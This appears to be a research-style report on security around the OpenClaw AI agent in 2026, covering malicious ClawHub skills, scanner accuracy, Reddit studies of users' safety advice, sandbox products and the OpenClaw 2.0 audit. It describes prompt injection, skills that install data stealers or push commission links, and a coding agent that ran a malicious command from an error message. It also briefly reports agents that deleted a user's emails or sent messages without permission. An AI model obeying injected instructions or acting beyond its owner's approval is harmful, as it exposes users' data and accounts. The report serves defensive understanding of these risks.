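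Later figures for ClawHub differ even more. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examined the 67,453 skills on the marketplace at the end of May. ClawHub's automatic review had judged only 206 of them (0.3%) malicious and another 37.8% "suspicious". Several of the researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation or for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners, but they acknowledge the data's limits and warn against using it to estimate how common malicious skills are. TechInformed reports that the security company Snyk, which used a different measure, found 283 skills with critical flaws that exposed passwords or keys.

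| Share | What it counts | Skills examined | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | Malicious skills | 2,857 on ClawHub, early February 2026 | Koi |
| 8% | Malicious skills | Over 10,700 on ClawHub, mid-February 2026 | Koi |
| 7% | Critical flaws that exposed passwords or keys | 3,984 on ClawHub, early 2026 | Snyk, in TechInformed |
| 26% | Any weakness, deliberate or careless | 31,132 on two other marketplaces, December 2025 | Liu and colleagues |
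| 0.3% | Malicious, according to automatic review | 67,453 on ClawHub, end of May 2026 | Koc and colleagues |

Moderation probably explains some of the fall from 12% to 0.3%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Koi looked at everything attackers had uploaded, while Koc and colleagues looked at what remained after months of removals, and different judges decided what was malicious. Even careful researchers disagree about which skills are malicious. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) re-examined 157 skills that an earlier study had labeled malicious and could confirm only 95. The others were harmless, risky without any sign of bad intent, or too unclear to classify.

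### Scanning, and what got through

On 2 or 3 February, just after Koi's audit, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, added a way for users to report skills. A user still had to install a bad skill or read it closely before they could warn others.

Automatic scanning followed within days. When a publisher uploads a skill, ClawHub bundles the files and checks whether VirusTotal already has a record of them. If it doesn't, VirusTotal analyzes the bundle with Google's Gemini model, which examines both what the code does and what the skill is supposed to do. ClawHub approves skills that pass, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rechecks every active skill daily, in case a previously harmless one has changed. *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) links the introduction of scanning to the reports of malicious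 skills.

In its announcement, OpenClaw called the scanning "not a silver bullet", because a skill can cause harm through plain-language instructions that match no known virus. It still advised users to check the permissions a skill requests, start with publishers they trust and report suspicious behavior. The project also appointed Jamieson O'Reilly, who had fixed the gateway's login in January, as its lead security adviser.

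Blocking known malware turned a safety norm into a default. Before February, each user had to inspect a skill or rely on somebody who had. After that, users got the same protection whether or not they had heard of ClawHavoc. In the formula for expected incidents, *a*, the share of users with the protection, rose to nearly 100% for people who installed skills from ClawHub. The share of incidents that the scanning prevents, *e*, remained uncertain.

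ClawHub's automatic audit certainly did not catch every malicious skill. In June, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described five malicious skills it had found on ClawHub between February and May, all still available for download. Two of them, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and used the same trick as ClawHavoc, a fake prerequisite that installed a data-stealing program. The audit had passed one of these two and given no verdict on the other. More than 300 skills had used this trick in the winter, so a scanner should have recognized it.

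A third skill contained a file so large that scanners failed to examine it properly. Another security team, at JFrog, had described the skill publicly in March, but it was still available in mid-May, so this was a failure of follow-up more than of detection.

The last two were attempts to profit from users without infecting their computers, and neither needed to steal a password. One presented itself as a financial adviser and steered people toward products through links that earned its publisher a commission. Antivirus software isn't designed to catch bad financial advice, and the skill downloaded its list of products each time it ran, so the publisher could change the recommendations after the skill had passed its scan. The other had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in a scheme that let its operator buy a new token cheaply before anyone else.

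OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. On 1 June ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills. Unit 42 did not claim to have found every malicious skill, so five among tens of thousands can't be treated as a failure rate. Unit 42's parent company sells protection against such threats, including a product from Koi, so it has a commercial reason to publicize these finds. Even so, the removals confirm that the threat was real. Unit 42 advised verifying each publisher and reading a skill's files line by line, which puts the work back on users, most of whom won't do it.

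Adding more scanners doesn't solve the problem by itself, because they often disagree. ClawHub had three by the end of May: VirusTotal, a set of rules that looks for dangerous code, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for skills that request too much power or lack a clear explanation of what they do. Koc and colleagues found that 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 6.8%. Combining the scanners makes sense because they look for different things, but it also produces far more warnings.

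Yang and colleagues found that by late 2026, SkillSpector was recommending against installing 45.8% of the skills on ClawHub. A user who followed this advice would have to avoid almost half the marketplace, while ignoring it would soon become a habit. This resembles approval fatigue, but happens before installation.

A better scanner might not solve this either. The best marketplace scanner in Yang's tests missed 4.9% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. If ClawHub really had 206 malicious skills in May, that scanner would have caught about 196, missed 10 and raised almost 12,000 false alarms. Blocking everything it flagged would badly damage the marketplace, so most flags would have to be warnings, and the user would again have to decide.

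Users also couldn't simply rely on publishers they trusted. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling Roku TV devices, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, that ClawHub marked as suspicious. The tool was genuine, but it didn't properly disclose that it included ways to send commands through Telegram. The maintainer apparently meant no harm, but anyone who installed it because of the author's reputation would still have given other people a possible way in.

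### Which incidents count

When a community learns from its members' stories, it learns most from failures they can see. Yue watched her emails disappear, but someone whose weather skill copied their keys saw only a weather forecast, and someone with the dishonest financial adviser saw a recommendation that may even have been reasonable. These users had nothing to post about, and reports of such cases came almost entirely from security companies that went looking for them. Forum advice based on users' own experience is therefore likely to give too much weight to deletions and surprise bills, and too little to theft.

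Embarrassment keeps some incidents from being reported. Windows Central quotes a user who reminded Yue that she was "a safety and alignment specialist" before asking whether she had done it intentionally. Yue had joked about being humbled, and her position probably made it easier to be open. A freelancer whose agent had deleted a client's email would have good reasons to say nothing. Pilots in the United States can report their mistakes confidentially to a program run by NASA. OpenClaw users had no such system, though the maintainer's offer to hear from the bot's owner anonymously was a small attempt at something similar.

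Fame affects which of the remaining stories spread. Fortune (2026) notes that Yue had a modest following but was, for one day in February, the most talked-about person at Meta. Samer puts the views of her post at 9.6 million. People who had lost whole computers to coding agents in 2025 mostly got a few replies on a forum. Her post spread further because of her job, since an AI safety expert who can't stop her own agent makes a better story than a stranger with the same problem. The attention is probably why the stop phrases were, usefully, changed so quickly, but it is a poor way to decide which problems to fix first.

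Public databases could correct for this if they collected ordinary users' reports, but they depend heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database added the incident with Yue's inbox on 18 June, almost four months after it happened, and based the entry on a single news article. The OECD's monitor collects cases automatically from news coverage. A researcher who used either one to count OpenClaw accidents would mostly be counting those that journalists chose to cover.

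The formal advisory about OpenClaw's malicious-link flaw was more precise than any of the stories about Yue's inbox. It named the affected versions, so users could find out in a minute whether they were at risk and fix the flaw by updating. But this format suits only faults in particular versions of a program, not problems like an unwanted dating profile or an instruction that disappears because a mailbox is large.

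Governments also issued broader warnings. China's national computer emergency team published an alert about OpenClaw, and six agencies, including Australia's cyber security center and the US National Security Agency, jointly urged organizations to adopt AI agents with care. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* explains that such documents are little help to beginners because the language is technical, the steps are often unclear, and many readers couldn't carry them out anyway. But anyone who used email could understand Yue's story, even if they drew the wrong lesson from it.

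The guide's solution is a skill called Aegis4All, which checks an installation and helps the user repair it. Koi had already offered a skill called Clawdex, which checks other skills against Koi's list of malicious ones. These tools can protect people who would never finish a written guide. But to use them, worried beginners have to install another add-on from a marketplace where, by mid-February, Koi had found malware disguised as security scanners.

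## January to July 2026: what users advised on Reddit and how they set up their agents

OpenClaw users exchanged much of their everyday advice on forums, and two research groups studied these exchanges on Reddit. Akhond and colleagues collected the security advice that users gave each other from January to July 2026. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined how people described their own agents between 31 January and 26 April. Most of the advice was about limiting what an agent could access, but some of the people happiest with their agents were looking for more things to connect them to.

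### Finding advice in 25,000 posts

Akhond and colleagues started with more than 25,000 posts from 13 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) about OpenClaw or closely related subjects. With comments, they had 175,984 entries, too many to read by hand, so they wrote a prompt describing the relevant security concerns, refined it with 20 example posts, and ran it on two freely downloadable language models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen-3-32B. Both models flagged 1,218 posts. Human reviewers kept 162 that described a concrete security concern.

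Most of the flags were false alarms because the researchers designed the prompt so that the models would flag doubtful cases too. This was sensible, since a reviewer can discard an irrelevant post but never sees a relevant one that the models failed to flag.

The advice came from the 1,787 comments under the 162 posts. A model flagged 462 of them, and reviewers kept the 315 that recommended something a reader could do, leaving out jokes, vague opinions and plain product recommendations. Many comments made several suggestions, so the 315 comments yielded 543 suggestions, which the researchers sorted into seven groups. Two people judged each suggestion separately and agreed completely on 96.8% of them. A third person settled the rest.

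The high agreement means that the reviewers applied the categories consistently, but it doesn't show how much advice they missed. They took suggestions only from replies in threads where the original post raised a security concern. They would not have counted a detailed safety guide published as a post, or a good tip in a thread about choosing a server if the original post didn't raise security.

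### What users recommended

| Type of advice | Share of suggestions | Typical suggestion | When the user has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | 27% | Give the agent a narrow key for each task | When connecting an account or tool |
| Isolation | 17% | Use a container, a virtual machine or read-only folders | Mostly during setup |
| Monitoring | 14% | Keep a record of what the agent did | Throughout use |
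| Trust in add-ons | 12% | Write your own skills or review other people's | Before each installation |
| Credentials | 10% | Keep real passwords out of experiments | When adding a service |
| Human approval | 10% | Confirm changes before the agent makes them | At each risky action |
| Network limits | 10% | Keep the agent off the public internet | Mostly during setup |

Least privilege (giving a program only the access it needs for its task), isolation, credentials and network limits together made up 64% of the suggestions. All four reduce what an agent can damage, or what an attacker can take, after something goes wrong. Isolation of every kind accounted for only about one suggestion in six, although "run it in a container" may be the best-known rule about agents.

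Monitoring and human approval, which need the user's repeated attention, made up about a quarter. People are more likely to drop these over time, and some versions are weak even when people keep using them. One user wrote, "I ask it for confirmation before it makes any changes." If that request is only a message to the agent, it has the same weakness as Summer Yue's instruction about her inbox. A permission prompt is much stronger, but both count as human approval in these figures.

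Neither backups nor spending limits have a group of their own, although backups would have helped in all of the 2025 deletions and spending limits were among the most useful rules for AutoGPT. This is probably partly because the researchers were looking for security concerns, and a user who loses a folder or gets a large bill may not think of it as a security problem.

Akhond and colleagues also classified the problems themselves, using a standard catalog of software weaknesses. For this they added 180 of the 358 reports with a security label on OpenClaw's GitHub page. The posts and reports received 521 weakness labels, since one report can describe several weaknesses. Poor access control accounted for 35.3% of the labels, exposure of sensitive information for 18.4%, and injection, which includes prompt injection and some older kinds of attack, for 16.7%.

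The advice fits the access problems well. No group of advice matches the injection problems, probably because users can't fix injection themselves and can only limit the damage. Monitoring made up 14% of the advice, while weak monitoring was only 3.5% of the problems. Users can recommend better records after almost any mishap, but records mostly help explain a loss afterward.

Some of the GitHub reports led to changes in the software. One fix improved logging, because poor records had made prompt injection hard to detect. Of the 180 reports, 137 were already closed when the researchers collected them, though a project can close a report without fixing the problem.

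### How many posts the filter could have missed

To check whether their filter had discarded relevant posts, the researchers read 200 randomly chosen posts that both models had rejected and found no security concerns. This is reassuring, but 200 is a small sample from a large collection.

The audit found no relevant posts in a random sample of 200 rejected ones, but at the usual 95% confidence level, up to about 1.5% of all rejected posts could still have been relevant. At that rate, a sample of 200 would contain no relevant posts about 5% of the time (0.985^200 ≈ 0.05). The filter rejected roughly 23,800 posts, so it could have missed some 350 relevant ones, more than twice the 162 that the study found.

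The true number could be far lower than this upper limit. Three smaller audits, one for each model and one for the two combined, each included 100 rejected posts and also found no misses. If all 500 posts were one random sample, the limit would fall to about 0.6%, or 140 posts, still nearly as many as the study found.

But the 200 audited posts weren't quite a random sample, because they included none of the posts that only one model had flagged. The filter had discarded those posts too, since a post needed flags from both models to reach a reviewer, and they are the most likely place to find missed concerns. Akhond and colleagues rightly call their counts "lower-bound estimates".

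Even if the researchers missed 350 posts that raised a security concern, security would still be a minor topic in these forums, with its share of posts rising from about 0.6% to 2%. The percentages for each kind of advice are less certain. If the missed posts each attracted as many suggestions as the others, they would add about 1,200, twice as many as the researchers counted. If those posts were mostly about lost files and surprise bills, backups and spending limits would look much more popular.

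### Are users making up for missing safeguards?

Akhond and colleagues think the repeated advice means users often "compensate for missing or weak built-in safeguards". They want developers to make protections the default so that users don't have to learn about them from a forum.

The argument works well for isolation, since OpenClaw's sandbox was optional, but less well for network limits, because an ordinary installation already had strict defaults by the end of January. People still gave advice about networks. Some may have had older versions or containers that changed the network settings, and others may have been repeating a rule they had learned earlier. Continued advice is therefore weak evidence that a protection is missing.

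Some advice can't become a default. A developer can ship an agent without access to email, but can't decide for the user whether an assistant that sorts the mail is worth the risk. A strict default gives the user a safe starting point, but the user still has to choose how far to loosen it.

### How people described their own agents

Ma and colleagues searched Reddit for OpenClaw's current and former names and found 1,100,308 posts and comments. A language model screened these for accounts of the writer's own experience and kept 187,479. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, then chose an excerpt from each and labeled the main thing the writer cared about, such as privacy or cost, and the part of the agent involved. It also labeled whether the writer was getting what they cared about, in which case the researchers call the value "met". After further exclusions, 73,093 posts and comments remained,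 covering 21 values in six groups.

| Value group | What it covers | Met | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous operation | Pursuing one's goals while the agent works | 77.3% | 60.3% |
| Reviewability | Seeing and approving what the agent does | 53.9% | 60.4% |
| Affordable operation | Money and computing resources | 47.9% | 44.4% |
| Dependable operation | Whether the agent works reliably | 46.9% | 56.7% |
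| Bounded reach | Limits on what the agent can access | 44.4% | 55.2% |
| Equitable access | Whether people can use it at all | 42.8% | 51.6% |

People complain more about some parts of an agent than others, so the "expected" column shows the rate each group would have had if its posts had matched the average for the parts they discussed. Bounded reach was 10.8 percentage points below its expected rate, and autonomous operation was 17 points above. Posts about limits were therefore unusually negative, even allowing for their subject.

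The 44.4% figure is not the share of users who had set proper limits, because the model was told to choose "not met" if something the writer valued was under threat, missing or merely requested, as well as when somebody had violated it. A careful user who worried about an agent's access could therefore count as "not met", and one who never thought about access would not appear in this group. If good advice made more people worry, the figure could fall while their agents became safer.

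The labels varied in quality. In a trial with 50 posts, the first screen found only 78.3% of the accounts that people judged to be first-hand. Human coders later checked 400 posts and agreed with GPT-5 mini about the writer's main value 94.3% of the time. But they saw the model's answer before giving their own, and the researchers had already used the same posts to develop their definitions. Agreement was much lower for rare values. The large gap between autonomy and limits probably isn't a labeling error, but small differences between groups are less certain.

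Some of the posts may also be advertising. Two excerpts that Ma and colleagues publish praise the same product, and both use the unusual name "Run Lobster (OpenClaw)". One writer says it cut eight hours of work a week to 45 minutes, and the other says they switched to it after three failed attempts to install OpenClaw. Both could be real customers, but the screening allowed promotional posts that contained a specific opinion, so advertisements could have been included.

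### Limits at installation, then more access

About 7,200 of the posts and comments, or one in ten, were about limiting an agent's reach. More than twice as many were about cost. Only a third of those about reach mentioned any consequence for the writer. The most common was exposure to risk, with 719 cases, which included both expected harm and harm already suffered. Ma and colleagues concluded from the excerpts they read closely that the risk people described was "access, not damage". For example, one person was afraid to connect the agent to company data.

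People generally described setting these limits when they installed the agent. One put it on a rented Amazon server to keep it away from personal files. Another gave each agent its own virtual machine. A third user's bot checked the identity of someone on Telegram and ended the conversation, which the user credited to precautions taken beforehand. This is encouraging because such limits keep working when the user isn't paying attention.

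But a decision made at installation depends on how well the user understands the program. One commenter claimed that OpenClaw's default settings opened the gateway to every network, and Ma and colleagues repeat the claim as fact. According to the project's own records, it is wrong for ordinary installations, although containers are more complicated. A confident mistake on a forum can evidently spread into research as well as into other users' settings.

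In posts about autonomy, Ma and colleagues found that users "kept widening what the agent could touch". One person with no coding experience wanted OpenClaw to open programs and search the web. Another was working on "getting mine a phone number, and access to a debit card". A third wrote that the biggest improvement came from letting the agent change its own environment.

As these examples show, each new connection lets the agent do another job. The benefit is usually obvious the same day, while the added risk may never lead to a loss. Users could therefore gradually become less cautious, as Johann Rehberger warned.

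However, the evidence for a general trend is thin. One researcher read 240 excerpts closely and discussed the themes with the team. Only 40 of the excerpts were about autonomy, and Ma and colleagues don't say how many of those described wider access. They also couldn't tell which posts came from the same author, so they never observed anyone's agent gaining access over time. The beginner who wanted OpenClaw to open programs asked how to do it and may not have succeeded.

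Giving an agent more access doesn't always go against safety advice. Many guides recommend giving an agent its own accounts, and a separate phone number is consistent with that. A debit card with $50 on it is safer than the user's main credit card. The risk depends on how much the agent could lose or damage through each connection, and short Reddit comments rarely include that information.

The work of supervising an agent also pushed users toward fewer checks. Of 1,914 posts and comments about this work, only 29.4% came from writers who were getting what they cared about, and the rate was below half in all six groups.

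People seemed to complain less about checks before or after the agent worked. One user required approval only for outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human", and otherwise let the agent work. Requests for permission in the middle of a task were more annoying, especially if the user had already given it. A Mac mini owner thought the repeated requests meant there was a mistake in the setup, though some of them may have come from macOS and not OpenClaw. Another user ran OpenClaw on a computer without a screen, where the approval windows never appeared, and had to keep a browser open to approve each step.

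Someone in either position has a good reason to turn the prompts off, and may feel that they are fixing a fault. Ma and colleagues suggest that an approval should stay valid for similar actions, and that approval requests should arrive in the same chat app as the agent's other messages. This would remove many pointless interruptions, but an approval that covers too many actions becomes another form of auto-approve.

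### Why neither study measures compliance or harm

Together, the two studies suggest a gap between advice and practice. Reddit users mostly told each other to restrict their agents, while satisfied users talked about what their agents could do with more access. But these may have been different people, so someone who recommended a virtual machine may have used one consistently, and someone who wanted to give an agent a debit card may never have read the advice.

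Akhond and colleagues counted suggestions, so a comment that persuaded a hundred readers counted the same as one that everybody ignored. They didn't know what settings anyone used, including the people who gave the advice. Ma and colleagues came closer to measuring actual behavior, but they relied on what people chose to write about themselves. Neither group had session records like Anthropic's, which showed how often Claude Code users turned on auto-approve.

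Harm is just as hard to measure from these figures, because each of the 162 security posts counts equally, whether it expresses a fear, repeats news or describes personal experience. One mentions "900+ exposed Clawdbot gateways", which sounds like a security company's count rather than something that happened to the writer. The quotation in the title of Akhond's paper describes what a malicious email could do. Another user, however, reported that an agent had sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

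Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for harm more directly in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, using a language model to find 575,000 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 about harm from AI. Posts about agents' privacy and security problems rose steeply in early 2026, faster than the collection as a whole. Most posts about runaway agents described actions that the user hadn't approved or couldn't stop in time. In one case, a coding agent found a malicious command in an error message and ran it to "fix" the error, which gave an attacker access to the computer.

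These accounts are good evidence that serious accidents and attacks happened to ordinary users, but they don't measure the risk per user. The number of people using agents was also growing quickly, and if it doubled while their habits stayed the same, forums would probably get about twice as many reports. Rowe and colleagues also counted fears that caused real distress, and they describe the posts they studied as "noisy traces" of harm. In a check of 50 posts that their model had selected, 70% were actually about harm from AI.

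None of these studies provides a value for *a*, the share of users who have a protection, or *e*, the share of incidents it prevents, in the formula for expected incidents. Akhond's group and Ma's group both recommend safer defaults, but Ma and colleagues admit that their data don't show that a narrower default would have prevented any incident. A better study would follow the same users for several months, record their settings and ask about losses. Ma and colleagues propose following individual users through interviews or diaries, which would at least show whether people widen access as they gain experience.

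### Agents that warn each other

OpenClaw agents on Moltbook sometimes posted warnings too. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They counted a post as an instruction if it contained words such as "run", "use" or "should", and 18.4% of posts did. They counted a comment as enforcing a norm if it contained words such as "unsafe" or "risky". Instructions drew a higher share of warnings than other posts, but this method can't tell a dangerous command from harmless advice, and the researchers didn't know whether any agent had followed an instruction or heeded a warning. In Bicchieri's account, human norms depend on people expecting things of each other and adjusting their behavior accordingly, and there is little sign of that on Moltbook. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs and posting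 rules, so a warning may reflect the owner's instructions. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found that among threads with comments, 91.4% of the agents that started them never returned to comment. Agents also ignored the site's gentle guidance, such as a request to upvote good posts, until it became an explicit step in the checklist they downloaded. Hard limits on how often they could post changed their behavior immediately.

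## March to November 2026: isolation becomes a product, but stays optional in OpenClaw

In early 2026, OpenClaw users who wanted to isolate the agent usually had to follow a long guide. From March, companies offered ready-made isolation that took one command to install. OpenClaw's developers fixed many flaws over the same months, but by default the agent still ran commands directly on the user's computer.

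### Ready-made isolation

NVIDIA launched NemoClaw at its GTC conference in March. In the announcement of its foundation, OpenClaw describes NemoClaw as one command that installs OpenClaw, NVIDIA's open Nemotron models and OpenShell, which runs agents in a sandbox. NVIDIA's *What's the difference between running OpenClaw with the stock OpenShell community sandbox* lists what NemoClaw adds to OpenShell. The agent's home folder is read-only, OpenClaw's settings folder is locked, and the agent can write only to two data folders and the folder for temporary files. NemoClaw also keeps sensitive environment variables, which often contain keys, out of the sandbox and removes compilers and network tools that an attacker might use.

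The user still has to supply the credentials. A setup wizard checks that they work and connects the agent to Telegram, Slack or Discord. But a working key may permit far more than the agent needs, and the user has to decide how much access to give it.

In independent tests by Niu and colleagues, NemoClaw was barely harder to attack than OpenClaw, although these features sound like a large improvement. NVIDIA last updated its list in June, so the version they tested may have lacked some of the protections.

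Docker (2026) announced Docker Sandboxes on 31 March. Each agent runs in its own microVM, a small virtual machine that starts in seconds. Unlike a container, a virtual machine doesn't share the core of the host's operating system, so it is harder to escape from. The product runs coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and also OpenClaw and NanoClaw, a similar agent by Gavriel Cohen. The microVM isolates NanoClaw whatever NanoClaw's own settings are. Docker points out that users no longer need to buy a Mac mini to keep such an agent away from their files.

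Docker markets Docker Sandboxes as a safe way to use YOLO mode. Since 2025, users had told each other to skip approval only inside a container, but many had skipped it without setting one up. Starting an agent through Docker Sandboxes isolates it and lets it run without approval in one step.

Users still have to decide what an agent can access from inside the sandbox. In Docker's example, the user steps away and returns to find passing tests and an open pull request. The agent needs access to a GitHub account to open that pull request, and Docker confirms that agents in its sandboxes can still use secrets and open network ports. An assistant that sorts email likewise needs access to the mailbox, so a microVM would not have protected Summer Yue's messages.

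OpenClaw's built-in sandbox covers less of the program but starts with stricter limits on what it does cover.

| Product | What runs inside | Files | Network and accounts | Left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's sandbox | Commands and file tools, but not the main process | A separate folder, with the agent's usual workspace hidden | No network by default | Turning it on, building the container image, adding programs and keys |
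| NemoClaw | OpenClaw | Read-only home folder, a few writable folders | Chat apps and model provider connected during setup | Choosing accounts and limiting their keys |
| Docker Sandboxes | The whole agent, in a microVM | Whatever the user lets in | Agents can open ports and use secrets | Setting the boundary, choosing keys |

### A foundation and a flood of contributions

OpenClaw's leadership also changed in February, when Peter Steinberger announced on his blog, steipete, that he was joining OpenAI and would move OpenClaw into a foundation to keep it open source. OpenAI became a major donor to the OpenClaw Foundation. It also provided a security tool for checking the code and set up Claw Labs, an internal team led by Steinberger that works on shared improvements. The foundation describes itself as independent, and Steinberger has insisted that OpenAI hired him, not OpenClaw. Still, the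 project's most prominent developer works for one of its main donors, which makes outside security checks more valuable.

The maintainers' most immediate problem was the amount of code people sent them. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, the project had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks by 26 August. Some contributors used automated systems to search the project for problems and opened hundreds of pull requests each. Steinberger called them "prompt requests", because an agent had usually written the code.

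A good proportion of the accepted first contributions came from people who weren't developers. The maintainers welcomed these contributors and often rewrote their code. This let users fix problems that mattered to them, but it also meant that people were proposing changes they couldn't fully judge to a program with access to other people's computers.

Some contributors also tried to fake a good reputation. OpenClaw gave contributors badges based on how many of their pull requests it had accepted, and the maintainers treated the badges as a sign of trust. Vincent Koc, the foundation's chief architect, said people copied other contributors' pull requests to collect more badges. The maintainers began looking for better evidence, such as screenshots of tests and the contributor's conversation with the agent. They also used AI to review code that AI had written.

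### OpenClaw 2.0

On 30 August, OpenClaw released version 2026.8.1, which it called OpenClaw 2.0. TechSpot reports 933 contributors, 569 of them new, and more than 16,000 merged pull requests, about half of the project's total. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that development took nearly seven weeks. That is more than 300 merged pull requests a day, far too many for a small group to read closely.

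The new setup looks for the user's existing ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, keys and local models. It leaves most other settings for later, when the user can change them by talking to the agent. In January, Shadow had warned people who couldn't use a command line to stay away, but by August users hardly needed one.

Easier setup also let the developers enforce some of the old advice. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, notes that the setup now refuses a network installation that would expose OpenClaw without a login. This protects newcomers who have never heard the rule about public ports from the worst way of breaking it.

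The changes to isolation were narrower. The security notes for OpenClaw *v2026.8.1* describe a sandbox in which the program prepares code from outside contributors. OpenClaw also stopped automatically running Git hooks, scripts that come with a project and could contain an attack. This helps people whose agents work on strangers' code, but ordinary commands still ran outside a sandbox by default. Even when OpenClaw sends work to another machine, the user has to opt in to a container.

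Users who upgraded also might not get all of the new limits. Version 2.0 lets them give each session read-only, guarded, workspace or full access, but existing sessions without such a setting keep the old rules. A new screen shows what access an external plugin requests before the user installs it, but plugins that were already on keep their access. Plugins still run inside OpenClaw's main process, so the screen helps the user decide whether to trust a plugin but doesn't restrict what the plugin can do.

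Version 2.0 also has a store for passwords and keys. OpenClaw can insert a protected key into an approved web request without showing the model the key, so a prompt injection can't extract it just by getting the model to repeat it. But the store is not encrypted on disk and relies on file permissions to keep other users out. Those permissions may not stop an agent whose commands run under the owner's account. OpenClaw warns that hiding keys from the model does not isolate them if the agent can read an unencrypted copy on disk.

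Encryption would protect the keys on a stolen disk or in a copied backup. It would help less against a hijacked agent, because a program that uses keys unattended must be able to decrypt them. Keeping the agent's commands away from the key store is better protection, but OpenClaw's two safeguards, the sandbox and the hidden insertion of keys, are hard to use together. Hidden insertion works only for certain commands that run on the gateway's own machine, not for commands in containers. A user who turns on the sandbox may therefore have to give the container a real key, which the agent can read.

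InfoQ reports that some users had broken gateways, lost automations and trouble logging in to models after the upgrade, though others had no problems. A bad upgrade can make people put off the next one, and with it the latest security fixes.

### The Trail of Bits audit

Some of the fixes in version 2.0 came from an audit by the security company Trail of Bits, part of an OpenAI program called Patch the Planet that looks for flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the first week. OpenAI explains that security engineers review the findings before passing them on because AI tools can find flaws faster than maintainers can check them. This review was probably as useful as the search itself for a project already overwhelmed by pull requests.

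The audit of OpenClaw confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of the foundation's report. None was critical, two were high severity, 16 were medium and six were low. Version 2.0 and 2026.7.33, a long-term support version, both included fixes for every vulnerability that needed action, so users nervous about upgrading to 2.0 could still get them.

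Several of the flaws involved permissions that changed or disappeared during a task. An agent with limited access might pass part of its work to a second agent without passing on the limits. A long task might also keep running with someone's old access after the owner had withdrawn it. Such mistakes matter more in an always-on agent than in a program that finishes in a second, and users couldn't have found or fixed them by following a setup guide.

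The absence of critical flaws is encouraging, but other researchers had already searched OpenClaw heavily and may have found the worst ones earlier. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's media and technology regulator, reports that by late April a public vulnerability database listed more than 400 flaws in OpenClaw, including over 100 of high severity and more than ten critical ones.

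The count also depends on what qualifies as a vulnerability. OpenClaw takes no action on reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets around a login, a policy or the sandbox. It considers running commands on the host without asking the user to be part of the design. If an agent with default settings obeyed a malicious web page and deleted its owner's photos, OpenClaw might not classify this as a flaw in its code. If the auditors used the same definition, their 24 findings are a poor measure of the danger users face most directly.

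### Why the sandbox is still optional

The main defense of the default is that OpenClaw serves an owner who trusts it. The security guide assumes one trusted operator for each gateway and describes running commands without a prompt as "intentional UX", a deliberate design choice. The owner could run any of these commands by hand, so a strict sandbox can seem to protect the computer from its owner.

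The maintainers told GitHub that tighter restrictions on the agent's workspace led to user complaints, while looser ones could lead to security incidents. Steinberger said it was hard to make OpenClaw both convenient and "safe enough as a default".

OpenClaw's sandbox guide describes several problems that users might complain about. The container has no network connection by default, so attempts to install extra software fail. The standard image lacks Node, which some skills need, and the container doesn't receive the keys stored in the host's environment. If the user hasn't built the image first, sandboxed commands stop with an instruction to build it. A newcomer whose first request ended in such an error might well give up on OpenClaw, though the guide doesn't give these problems as reasons for leaving the sandbox off.

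The argument from trust is weaker. Trusting the owner doesn't make the owner's email safe for the agent to read, and OpenClaw's guide tells users to "assume the model can be manipulated". Even without an attacker, an agent can delete the wrong folder. An earlier version of the sandbox guide, shipped in June, said the sandbox wasn't perfect but recommended it for when the model "does something dumb".

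OpenClaw has also moved away from the single user this argument describes. Version 2.0 introduced shared sessions, and a newer version of OpenClaw's security page expands the definition of the trusted operator to include a team whose members trust each other. Each additional person can bring in a malicious document or make a careless request. Pogorelec emphasizes that the new sharing controls are not a security boundary.

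Outside critics mostly accept that useful agents need broad access, but they want users to choose it knowingly. IMDA argues that accepting the risk should be "an intentional decision", not the result of a user overlooking the default settings. CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* recommends turning on the sandbox and advises non-technical users to wait for more mature versions. CertiK sells security services, but its advice is close to what OpenClaw's own maintainers were telling beginners in January.

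Complaints are also a biased guide to what the default should be. Users notice immediately when a sandbox stops their agent from installing a package, but those it would save from a deletion next month don't ask for one because they can't foresee the loss.

OpenClaw's existing "non-main" sandbox setting is a possible compromise. It isolates group chats and other secondary sessions but lets the owner's main conversation run on the host. Making it the default would contain requests from strangers in group chats while leaving the owner's normal use mostly unchanged. It would not protect against a malicious email that the agent read in the main conversation, and users would still need a working container.

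Judging by their record, the maintainers seem to impose a limit when few people have a good reason to avoid it. Hardly anyone needs a gateway without a login, so they made one compulsory. But many people want an assistant that can work with the files on their own computer, so isolation stayed optional. Separate products don't resolve this conflict, because they protect people who already know they want isolation, while everyone else still depends on somebody telling them about it.

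### A warning instead of a default

OpenClaw does give users a way to find problems in their installation. Its guide *Running the security audit* describes a command, "openclaw security audit", that checks, for example, whether strangers can message the agent, whether the gateway is open to the internet and whether other people on the computer can read its keys. The guide recommends running the command after every change to the settings.

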